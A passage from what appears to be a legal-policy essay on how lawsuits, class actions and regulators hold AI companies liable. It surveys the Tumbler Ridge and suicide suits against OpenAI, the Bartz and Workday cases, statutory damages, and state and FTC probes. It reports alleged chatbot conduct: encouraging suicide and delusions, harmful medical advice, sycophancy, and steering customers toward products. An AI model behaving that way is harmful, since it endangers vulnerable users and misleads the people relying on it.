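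The largest group of suits concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people on February 10, 2026. Seven victims or families sued OpenAI on April 29, alleging that it had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025. According to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents them, a safety team wanted to tell the police, but OpenAI's leaders overruled it and only closed the account. The plaintiffs also say that ChatGPT was defective because it neither challenged the shooter nor directed her to help, according to Michigan Public (2026). In September the same firm filed 30 more suits over the shooting, The Guardian (2026) reported.

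*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints against OpenAI on October 13 and 14, 2026. Four were injury suits by private people, one was a proposed class action over children's data, and eight were suits by state attorneys general. One of the injury suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April. Two others are by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of conversations with ChatGPT left them with psychosis.

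The tracker, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, did not keep a running total after it reached 13, and announced new suits one at a time at least up to March 2026. By December 1, 2026, a California judge was overseeing 33 suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If none of those are among the 37 Tumbler Ridge suits, the two groups total 70, and more than half are about one shooting.

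### One judge for the California suits

The 33 suits are in a coordinated proceeding, which California uses when similar cases are pending in different counties. One judge manages the evidence and legal questions the suits share. Each family keeps its own case and has to prove its own loss, unlike the members of a class action.

The February 2026 order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated the first 12 cases. In their request for coordination, the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that preparing eight of the cases for trial would mean questioning at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses under oath. If each of the 60 took eight hours of a lawyer's time at $250 an hour, the rate Shavell uses to estimate the cost of a simple suit, the total would be $120,000, or $15,000 per family. If each family had to question the same employees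 and experts separately, the cost would be about $76,000 per family. Neither figure includes experts' fees or the cost of reading the terabytes of records the lawyers expect.

OpenAI supported coordination too, while the Raines and the bank that represents Adams's estate opposed it. The order does not give their reasons for objecting, but it put all 12 cases on hold, and the Raines had been waiting the longest. Six months later, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team of four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member committee (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The cases appear to have no trial date yet.

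Schulman's court must still decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, strict product liability does not apply, and the families would have to prove that the company was careless. The families argue that OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, made ChatGPT a defective product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says that courts have usually treated software as a service, and predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation. Causation will be especially hard to prove for someone who was suicidal or delusional before using the chatbot.

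In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a related federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

### Which injuries reach court

Most of these suits involve a severe injury, a saved record of the conversation, a company that the plaintiff can identify and that can pay, and a law firm that specializes in such cases.

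The injuries in these suits are mostly deaths or serious mental illness. Newer suits concern medical advice. Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that one family alleges ChatGPT recommended a combination of drugs that killed a 19-year-old student. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor says its advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed her schedule for coming off the drug that was keeping her alive. Suing costs each family tens of thousands of dollars, so it makes sense that nobody is suing over a loss as small as $200 wasted on bad advice.

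Defamation is the main exception. In November 2025 the tracker listed six suits by people or businesses who said an AI system had published falsehoods about them, compared with 13 product liability suits. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let his case go ahead, according to Claims Journal (2026). Starbuck had no physical injury, but he could see the false statements and name the company that produced them. So a severe injury isn't essential when the harm is easy to see and the victim thinks enough money or reputation is at stake.

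A saved conversation helps people recognize an injury and identify who caused it, the stages that Felstiner and colleagues called naming and blaming. A parent who opens a dead child's account may find out what the chatbot said, and the family can show a jury the exact words. A job applicant who gets a low score from software has no similar record to read.

Victims don't always have a record of the chats. Adams's estate had screenshots and videos of chats that her son had posted publicly, according to Hoodline (2025). Shooting victims cannot know what the shooter typed into a chatbot, so their case depends on records inside OpenAI, which has acknowledged that it did not alert the police. When a woman sued over an ex-partner who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her, a judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers copies of his chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker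 to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. These plaintiffs needed someone to have kept the chats and some initial sign that the chats existed.

Each of these suits names a well-known company. A user knows which chatbot she opened, so she doesn't have to trace the harm to its source. Most of the defendants also have a lot of money, and plaintiffs who sued the smaller Character Technologies also sued Google. These suits therefore provide little evidence about harm from free models that people run on their own computers, or from operators that hide their identity.

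A handful of law firms have brought nearly all the chatbot injury suits. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project said they had six cases against Character Technologies and seven against OpenAI. The Tech Justice Law Project had also helped file the Raines' suit, for a total of 14, one more than the tracker had listed a week earlier. The lawyers say the Raines' case built largely on what they had learned from the Character.AI cases. Edelson PC, which now represents the Raines, works for a share of the winnings and advertises for clients on its website.

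These firms make suing possible for families who could never pay for it themselves, including some from other countries. Mathias Habib's father, a civil engineer in Lebanon, waited three months without news while the police examined his son's devices, and he eventually found American lawyers. But if the same few firms choose most of the cases, the suits partly reflect what those firms think they can win, and the four features may describe the clients lawyers choose better than the people chatbots hurt.

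Testing that would require comparing people who sued with similar people who did not, as Studdert and colleagues did with injured patients in Colorado. The two firms' files could help. In November 2025 the firms said they were investigating "dozens of other potential claimants", but they have not published how many people they turned away or why.

### How many people never sued

Court records cannot show how many people chatbots have harmed, because some victims and families never sue. Some families never look at the chats. Others read them and blame themselves, or do not want a public fight over a death. A person in the middle of a delusion may believe that the chatbot is helping. Allan Brooks, an entrepreneur in Ontario, had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks for almost two years before his delusion began, according to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025). He recovered enough to sue,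 but people who are still deluded would be missing from the records.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The plaintiffs' lawyers had put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 700 million that August, including 67.7 million in the United States. At that rate, about a million people worldwide would have such conversations each week, including about 100,000 in the United States.

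These signs of risk do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Many of these people were probably suicidal before they opened the app, and talking to it may have helped some of them. The weekly figure also doesn't measure how many different people show such signs over a year.

ChatGPT could have seriously harmed almost any number of them. Suppose for simplicity that the group is one million people and that each of the 33 coordinated suits represents one person in it whom ChatGPT seriously harmed.

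| Share of the million whom ChatGPT seriously harmed | People harmed | Share of them who sued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 33% |

Both shares in the first column are invented. If every injured person had the same losses and everyone who sued recovered in full, the last column would be q, the share of harm the company pays for. If avoiding damages were the company's only reason to take a precaution, the precaution would have to prevent about $300 of harm per dollar spent to be worth taking in the first row, but only about $3 in the second. Both rows have the same number of suits, so we can't use that number to judge which row is closer to the truth.

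To narrow the range, researchers would need a study like the Harvard team's review of hospital files. They could take a random sample of conversations with signs of suicidal intent, have clinicians judge whether the chatbot's replies made things worse, and find out what later happened to those users. But only the company has the conversations, and matching them to deaths would raise serious privacy problems.

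Some disputes leave the courts before producing a public result. A Texas judge sent one Character.AI case to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. The arbitrator had issued a partial award by September 2025. Companies may also pay people who threaten to sue but never file, and those payments would not appear in court records.

### What the settlements keep from other victims

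Character Technologies and Google know what they paid in January 2026, so keeping the amount confidential does not by itself weaken their reason to be careful. But it prevents other families' lawyers from using the amount to judge whether similar cases are worth taking, and other chatbot companies from using it to estimate what skipping a precaution might cost.

The settlement also ended Garcia's case before a jury could decide whether the app was defective or had caused her son's death. Evidence her lawyers gathered but had not yet filed in court may never become public. The next family to sue has to ask for such evidence again, and parents whose children still use the app cannot read it.

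However, Garcia's complaint and the ruling that let most of it proceed became public before the settlement. The lawyers who worked on her case later drew on that experience to sue OpenAI. Garcia's family settled after about 15 months, while the Raines have now waited longer than that without a trial. Families may have good reasons to accept money and privacy even when a public verdict would help others more.

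### What companies changed

AI companies have made several safety changes since the first suits. Most of these changes came soon after a suit, but other things could explain the timing.

| Date | Change | Earlier suit | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT | No death or injury suit against OpenAI | Users complained |
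| September 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls | The Raines', a month earlier | Press coverage; a federal inquiry into chatbots and children |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended chats | Five suits over harm to children | A new California law on companion chatbots |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT | At least eight suits that blamed GPT-4o | Newer models had replaced it for most users |

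The suits probably had some influence on the changes for minors, because those changes addressed the dangers the parents had described, but it is hard to say how much. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about helping people in distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. A company is unlikely to plan new safeguards in a few hours, so some of that work probably started earlier. OpenAI may have known that a suit was coming or been responding to the same deaths that led families to sue. The April 2025 change shows that user complaints can be enough to prompt a change when users can see the problem.

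A company may respond to a threat to sue before the suit is filed. In the stalking case, OpenAI said it had suspended the man's account on April 8, 2026, when it first learned of the situation. The woman sued the next day. Her lawyers say OpenAI's system had flagged him long before, and that a human reviewer had restored his account. A judge then ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked. That order is the clearest example of a suit controlling an AI company's actions, though it protected only one person from one user.

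It is unclear whether the broader changes made people safer. Mathias Habib died seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticized suicide in the weeks before his death and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. If this is true, the safeguards failed him, but we can't tell from one death how many others they prevented. Google responded to the Gavalas suit by saying that Gemini had referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times and that the company would keep improving its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

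Lawsuits may also check AI harms by prompting new laws. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that the growing number of cases could push Congress to pass safety standards before states or judges set their own. Such standards would protect people whose cases no lawyer would take.

### Suing without a lawyer

If AI makes it much cheaper to sue, more victims may sue, and companies would pay for more of the harm they cause. People without lawyers already use chatbots to write court papers. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public list of court decisions about filings that cite cases AI made up. By the end of 2025, the list included hundreds of decisions, many about people representing themselves.

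The list is good evidence that people without lawyers use AI, but weak evidence that more of them sue. It includes only filings in which somebody caught an error, and some of these people would have gone to court anyway. A rise in suits filed without lawyers would be better evidence, but it would not show whether the additional claims were good, since a chatbot can also persuade people to bring hopeless cases.

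Cheaper suits could matter a great deal for small losses that people notice. In the heating example, nobody sued because each owner's claim was worth $120 and a suit cost $5,000. If AI cut the cost to $50, every owner would have a reason to sue. The company would then expect to pay for 60 percent of the harm, far more than the one sixth needed to make it do the extra testing. The 200,000 owners whose valves still broke would spend $10 million on their suits instead of $1 billion. If the company spent another $10 million on its defense, the total would still be $30 million less than the $50 million that testing saves. But the courts would have to handle 200,000 cases, which could use up much of that $30 million.

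The chatbot injury suits are a much harder test. A parent can use AI to draft a complaint, but the case may also require psychiatrists, software experts and sworn testimony from OpenAI's employees. Specialist firms filed all 14 chatbot product liability suits known by mid-November 2025.

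## Class actions and fixed damages for small or hidden harms

Nobody sued over the heating tool because each owner's claim was worth $120 and a suit cost $5,000. A class action combines the 500,000 claims. With a 60 percent chance of winning $200 for each owner, the class can expect to recover 500,000 × $200 × 0.6 = $60 million. Suppose the case costs $5 million to prepare and the lawyers receive a quarter of whatever they win. They can expect $15 million in fees, compared with $30 from one owner's suit, so the case is well worth taking.

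The company now expects to pay for 60 percent of the harm, far above the one sixth at which testing becomes cheaper. It expects to pay $60 million if it skips the tests and $34 million if it runs them, which is $10 million for the tests and $24 million for the 200,000 valves that still break.

A class action also helps with harms that most victims overlook, because only one owner has to discover that the software ruined her valve. If a court lets her represent the others, the company may have to pay for the losses of people who thought their valves were simply old and would never have sued on their own.

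All of this depends on a judge allowing the class action. If the company thought the chance of that was below about 28 percent, it would expect to pay for less than one sixth of the harm and would skip the tests.

### What a court requires

A plaintiff who wants to represent a class must ask the court to certify it. In federal court, the class must be so large that naming every member as a plaintiff would be impractical, and its members must share at least one question of law or fact. The representatives must have claims typical of the class, and they and their lawyers must be able to protect every member's interests. If the class wants damages, the judge must also find that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones (predominance) and that a class action is better than the alternatives. Members of a damages class must receive the best practicable notice and can opt out.

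In the heating case, every owner's claim raises the same question of whether the software wears out valves. The company would reply that some valves failed because of hard water or age. The more the case depended on each valve's history, the weaker the argument for a class action would be.

The Supreme Court made classes harder to certify in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which women tried to sue on behalf of about 1.5 million female employees. Individual managers had discretion over pay and promotions, and the Court found nothing that connected their decisions.

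### How AI makes claims more alike or less

If Wal-Mart had used one algorithm for those decisions, experts could have tested it once for everybody. Many separate decisions now pass through one system, so the people affected have more in common. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation*, calls this a homogenizing effect. His examples include suits against RealPage, whose software suggests rents to landlords across the United States, and MultiPlan, whose software helps an estimated 100,000 health plans decide what to pay doctors and hospitals. RealPage argues that its software only makes recommendations and that each landlord decides whether to follow them. If so, some variety among decision-makers remains.

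AI can also make claims less alike, and so harder to group in a class action. Suppose a brokerage replaces a web page that every customer reads with a chatbot that gives personal advice. No two customers have the same conversation, and many chatbots give different answers to the same question. A court may have to read each conversation to decide who was misled. Wilf-Townsend cautions against overstating this problem, because human advisers also say different things to different customers. Claims become harder to group only where AI replaces something more uniform. The claims of the families suing OpenAI over suicides and delusions are hard to group because each depends on what ChatGPT told one person and how that person reacted.

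AI might help courts handle such differences. Wilf-Townsend imagines a carelessly designed program that missed some patients' cancers. If a better program exists, experts could run every patient's data through it to see who would have received a correct diagnosis, without a separate expert for each patient. *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* proposes more broadly that machine learning resolve individual questions so that the common ones predominate. The Supreme Court disparaged statistical shortcuts in *Wal-Mart* as "Trial by Formula", but in 2016 it allowed a class to use statistical evidence that its members could have used in individual suits. Courts may therefore accept a comparison of two diagnostic programs more readily than a general formula for deciding claims.

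Grouping claims also matters for losses much larger than $200, because class members can share one set of experts. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a $100,000 claim is worth bringing if it costs $30,000 to prove, but not if the experts needed to examine an algorithm raise the cost to $200,000.

Legislators can make classes easier to certify by changing what plaintiffs have to prove. One way is to make developers liable for their own choices, because a developer designs a system once while thousands of customers use it in different ways. In copyright cases, for example, it is fairly easy to check whether a company copied each author's book to train a model, but much harder to decide, output by output, whether the model reproduced too much of a book and whether the user tricked it into doing so.

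A law can also make using a forbidden tool a violation in itself. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant alleged that CVS used AI to judge applicants' honesty in video interviews, and that this amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts bans. If he was right, everyone who took the test had a claim, whether or not it affected the hiring decision. But a company may then owe money to people it did not harm.

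### Harms that only a group can prove

Sometimes experts can show that a system harmed many people but not which ones. Wilf-Townsend describes a brokerage whose chatbot steers customers toward products that earn the firm more. An unbiased chatbot would have recommended those products to 4,000 people, but this one recommended them to 5,000. Nobody can tell which 1,000 of the 5,000 are victims, because the chatbot's answers are partly random.

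Each of the 5,000 has only a 20 percent chance of being a victim, so none could show that the steering more likely than not caused her loss. If the average victim lost $500, the losses total $500,000. Wilf-Townsend suggests that the brokerage could pay that total to the whole class, or $100 per customer. This is the proportional liability that Stremitzer and Tabbach favor, applied to a group. This approach undercompensates the real victims and pays 4,000 people who lost nothing, but the brokerage pays for exactly the harm it did. American judges have been reluctant to divide damages this way, so a legislature would probably have to authorize it.

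A second kind of harm appears only when many people's contributions are added up. Suppose a company unlawfully trains a model on thousands of obscure books. Removing any one book would make no difference to the model, so no single author can show that the company profited from hers. But the model would be too poor to sell if all the books were removed, so the authors as a group have a strong argument for a share of the profits. Ordinary class action law combines claims that people already have, so the group could not recover unless judges stretched existing remedies or legislators created a new one.

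### Four cases

The four cases below had very different results. MiDAS is the automated system Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. Illinois's biometric privacy law has produced many suits, and the table shows the largest settlement with a single company.

| Case | Affected | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Possibly millions of applicants; more than 15,000 have joined | None so far | Since February 2023 |
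| Facebook, under the Illinois law | About 6.9 million users | $650 million | 2015 to first payments in 2022 |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | 482,460 books | $1.5 billion | 2024 to first payments in November 2026 |
| MiDAS | About 40,000 people | $20 million, plus about $21 million in earlier refunds | 2015 to final approval in 2024 |

The US District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned much as Wilf-Townsend does when it let the age claim in *Mobley*, a case about Workday's hiring software, proceed as a collective action. The court reasoned that whether the software has a disparate impact on applicants over 40 is a question with the same answer for everyone it scored, however much weight each employer gave the score. The judge also held that the huge number of people who might have been harmed was no reason to withhold notice from them.

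At the earlier stage, the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations that they were in a similar position, and the only consequence was that people received notice. The judge must now look much harder at the evidence. Workday wants her to break up the group alleging age discrimination and to reject nationwide classes of applicants alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. According to Bot Mutiny, it also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If the judge agrees with Workday, the 15,000 applicants would each have to sue alone, and few would have a claim worth the cost. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that the company must also answer claims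 under California law.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Anyone whose rights a company violates can recover $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. These are statutory damages, which means the law fixes the amount per violation and victims don't have to prove the size of their loss. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that victims need not show any injury beyond the violation itself.

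Facebook users sued over software that scanned faces in photographs and suggested whom to tag. Few of them could have named any loss, and many probably did not know that Facebook had made a template of their face. Fixed damages made their claims worth something, and because the software treated everyone's photographs the same way, the court could certify a class. Facebook settled for $650 million, or about $94 for each affected user. In November 2021, nine months after a judge approved the settlement, Facebook announced it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion face templates. The suit is a plausible reason for the decision, but Facebook also faced pressure from regulators and the public.

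Clearview AI, whose software searches billions of photographs taken from the internet, had too little money for a large settlement. In 2025 a judge approved a deal that gave the class a 23 percent stake in the company. The parties valued the stake at about $52 million.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. William Alsup, the judge then in charge of the case, found that training AI on copyrighted books was legal but acquiring pirated copies was not, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The claims were therefore about conduct in which Anthropic had treated every book the same way. The settlement covers this copying but leaves authors free to sue over what Claude writes, and Wilf-Townsend expects claims of that kind to be harder to group into a class action.

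Copyright law also provides statutory damages, but generally only if the owner registered the work in time. The class covered 482,460 books that met this condition. Anthropic would have owed about $360 million at the usual minimum of $750 a book, or about $72 billion at the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement. It settled for about $3,000 a book while its request to appeal the certification was pending. In a note for a New York University law journal, Chang argues that courts cannot certify most AI copyright classes that seek actual damages instead, because the judge would have to examine too many individual losses.

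From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, often without any employee checking the decision. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the decisions the computer had made alone and found that 93 percent were wrong. The people accused had to repay their benefits, plus penalties of up to four times the amount. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refunds or part of their wages.

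They sued the agency in September 2015, and the state argued that they had waited too long. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the deadline ran from when the state took their money, not from when it sent the notices. In 2022 the same court allowed them to seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights, and the state settled three months later. The state had stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases on its own years before it paid, which suggests that exposure mattered more than the money. Taxpayers funded the settlement, so it gave the officials who ran the system much less reason to be careful than a similar payment would give a company's owners.

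### Contracts that ban class actions

Many companies' contracts require arbitration, and they often ban class actions too. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers sued over about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule against class-action bans in consumer contracts. In 2018 it upheld such bans in employment contracts too. If the heating company's terms included such a ban, the $60 million case would become 500,000 separate claims again, each worth $120.

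In *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration* (2018), the law professor Cynthia Estlund estimated how many employment claims disappear in this way. She assumed that workers bound by arbitration have as many claims as workers who are free to sue, and compared the number of cases this would produce with the number arbitrators receive. By her estimate, between 315,000 and 722,000 claims a year were missing, and workers were filing fewer than 2 percent of the cases she expected. Employers that require arbitration may treat workers better than others do, or settle more complaints privately, which would make her estimate too high. But those differences would have to be enormous to explain a gap of this size.

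AI companies' terms differ on whether consumers can sue in court. As of late 2025, OpenAI's terms for American consumers required arbitration and banned class actions, although new users had 30 days to opt out. Anthropic's consumer terms then sent disputes to courts in California. According to Bot Mutiny, a judge recently refused to send a dispute over xAI's automatic subscription renewals to arbitration, finding that the company's sign-up page did not make the terms conspicuous enough.

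These contracts usually bind only people who agreed to them. Anthropic could not have used its customer terms against authors whose books it had pirated. Job applicants scored by software, or people whose faces appear in a database, may never have had a contract with the company that built the software or database. Bans on class actions are therefore a greater obstacle for customers with small losses than for strangers with hidden losses, unless an employer or website first makes the strangers accept similar terms.

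As a partial substitute for class actions, lawyers have filed thousands of arbitration claims at once. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, and the company owed about $9.5 million in initial fees for those cases. Companies have since rewritten their terms. OpenAI's 2025 terms, for example, would group similar claims into batches of up to 50. Lawyers must also find and sign up every claimant, so mass arbitration, unlike a class action, doesn't help people who don't know they were harmed.

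### Members who suffered no concrete harm

A person can sue in federal court only over a concrete harm, even if a statute entitles her to a fixed sum. The leading case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), began when a dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report showed his name as a match for one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. The company had put similar alerts in the files of 8,185 class members, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

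The Supreme Court held that only 1,853 class members could recover damages for the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to lenders or other businesses. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but TransUnion had not shown it to anyone during the period covered by the suit. The Court compared this to writing an insulting letter and leaving it in a drawer.

The ruling could exclude many people affected by AI. If software unlawfully gave a job applicant a low score, but the employer never looked at the score, she might have no claim for damages in federal court. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a judge can certify a class that includes such people, but it dismissed the case in June 2025 without an answer, so the question remains open.

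The ruling excludes some of the most useful plaintiffs for deterrence. TransUnion's method was just as careless for the 6,332 as for the others, and the two groups differed only by chance, in when a business asked for their reports. But a company that pays everyone whose file contains an error may pay for far more harm than it caused. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing, so Illinois courts can still hear claims that federal judges would dismiss.

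### Who collects the money

Many class members never claim their share of a settlement. *Consumers and Class Actions*, a 2019 staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, covered 149 settlements. Among those that required people to file a claim, the median claim rate was 9 percent, and the average weighted by the number of notices sent was 4 percent. In the Facebook settlement, about 22 percent of affected users filed claims, and each claimant received around $397.

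In *Bartz*, by contrast, owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the books by April 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The payment of roughly $3,000 per book gave owners a good reason to file a claim. The administrator also had a list of the works and collected addresses from more than 170 publishers, authors' groups and other sources. Notices reached owners connected with 99.5 percent of the books. A chatbot company may have its users' email addresses, but nobody has a list of the people an AI system harmed without their knowledge.

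Low claim rates leave victims uncompensated, but whether they weaken deterrence depends on what happens to the unclaimed money. Suppose the heating company settles for $60 million and victims claim only 9 percent. The company pays $5.4 million if it gets the unclaimed money back, but the full $60 million if that money goes to someone else.

| Type of settlement | Owners receive | Company pays | Share of harm paid for |
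|---|---|---|---|
| Unclaimed money goes to other owners or to charity | $5.4 million, or more if claimants divide the rest | $60 million | 60% |
| Company keeps unclaimed money | $5.4 million | $5.4 million | 5.4% |

The first settlement compensates few of the victims, but the company would have tested if it had expected to pay that much. The second also compensates few victims, and it would not have led the company to test, because 5.4 percent is far below the one sixth needed to make testing worthwhile. *Bartz* was the first kind, so Anthropic gets no money back for unclaimed books. A judge who cares about deterrence should therefore ask who keeps the leftover money before considering how many people file claims. When a company has its customers' payment details, the judge can often do better still by approving automatic payments that need no claim form.

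Class lawyers may care more about their fees than about how many people get paid. In *Bartz*, the lawyers first planned to ask for 20 percent of the fund and later requested 12.5 percent, or $187.5 million. The judge awarded about $101.6 million, according to The Authors Guild, and withheld a tenth of that award until the lawyers account for what class members received. Such supervision addresses some of the criticism of class lawyers, but it requires a judge with the time and inclination to do it.

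### When fixed damages exceed the harm

Fixed damages can be far larger than the harm. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had employees scan their fingerprints to see their pay records and use company computers. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan without proper consent was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 current and former workers, although nobody had shown that their fingerprints were misused. Some companies keep certain products out of Illinois. Sony, for example, does not sell its robot dog there because the dog recognizes faces.

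The same objection applies to *Bartz*. Alsup said Anthropic could have bought hard copies for as little as $1, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*. Even at $30 each, all the books in the settlement would have cost about $14.5 million, roughly 1% of what Anthropic agreed to pay.

Part of the problem is that fixed damages and class actions both address the same shortage of suits. If a law entitled each heating customer to $10,000 for a $200 repair, her claim would be worth $6,000 and she would have a reason to sue alone. But in a class action, the same law would expose the company to $5 billion for $100 million of harm, and the company might settle even if it had a good defense. Once a class action lets everyone recover, a large fixed sum is no longer needed to attract plaintiffs.

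Defenders of the Illinois law can reply that companies almost never pay these theoretical sums. White Castle settled for $9.4 million, or about $1,000 per worker before fees. A jury verdict led to a $228 million award against BNSF Railway for scanning 45,600 truck drivers' fingerprints. The judge threw out that amount because the law leaves damages to the court's discretion, and the company settled for $75 million. The reply is fairly strong for past payments, but a company planning a new product still has to consider the worst case.

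A better argument for large fixed sums is that they can make up for the many violations that never lead to a suit. If a company that pirates books pays only their cover price when caught, piracy never costs it more than buying them would. Paying a hundred times the cover price would fit the formula for multiplied damages only if the company had about a 1 percent chance of having to pay. Nobody knows the real chance, and fixed sums also have to cover harms that are hard to price, such as the loss of privacy.

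Illinois amended its law in August 2024 so that a company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person in the same way owes that person for only one violation. Under that rule, White Castle's maximum liability would have been about $47.5 million instead of $17 billion. The amendment kept the right to sue and the fixed sum per person. The federal Truth in Lending Act instead caps total statutory damages only in class actions, at $1 million or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. A cap that low may give a large company little reason to be careful, so the Illinois amendment looks like the better model for hidden AI harms.

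### Representative actions in Europe

The European Union relies on organizations, rather than individual plaintiffs and their lawyers, to bring collective claims. Under its Representative Actions Directive, which member states have had to apply since June 2023, approved consumer groups and public bodies can ask courts to stop illegal practices and order compensation for consumers. The directive covers violations of many EU laws, including those on data protection, product liability and AI. Each country decides whether consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out, but people who live in another country must opt in to a compensation claim.

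A consumer group can investigate a hidden practice and seek an order against it without waiting for someone like Mobley to complain. But this takes money. The directive generally makes the losing side pay the winner's costs, and European courts rarely award fixed or punitive damages that could fund the next case. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 would be appropriate for Facebook users who had merely lost control of their data, a tenth or less of what Illinois law allows. Where people have to opt in, most of those who never noticed the harm will stay out of the case, and the company will not have to compensate them. The directive also covers only consumers, so it would seldom help a rejected job applicant.

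## Enforcement by attorneys general and regulators

Attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, can sue businesses over unfair or deceptive practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a similar power nationally. An attorney general who suspects that the heating tool ruins valves can sue without finding an owner to act as plaintiff or getting a class certified, even if customers agreed to arbitration. State officials can often ask for a fine for each violation, so they don't have to prove what each one cost.

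### Demanding documents and acting on risk

Officials can demand a company's documents before they sue. Private plaintiffs normally get them only after filing a case, and often only after a judge has refused to dismiss it. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). The states want records on how OpenAI advertises, keeps users engaged, handles health data and treats minors and older people. They also asked about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. New York and California lead the investigation, and OpenAI says it is cooperating, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*.

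The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

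The FTC is better equipped to investigate than to make a company pay. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of winning money for consumers in court. A company that expected nothing worse than an FTC order would have little financial reason to take expensive precautions.

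Officials can also act before anyone has a claim for damages. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to OpenAI on August 3 that its conduct posed an imminent risk. They asked it to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it could run them responsibly, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Six of the 15 states sued OpenAI in October. A private person would struggle to do the same, because federal courts require a concrete harm and many state courts have similar rules.

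### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts. Some are for unfair and unconscionable practices under the state's consumer protection act, including collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Others are claims an injured user could also bring, such as negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The last is public nuisance, which lets a state act against something that endangers a community's health or safety.

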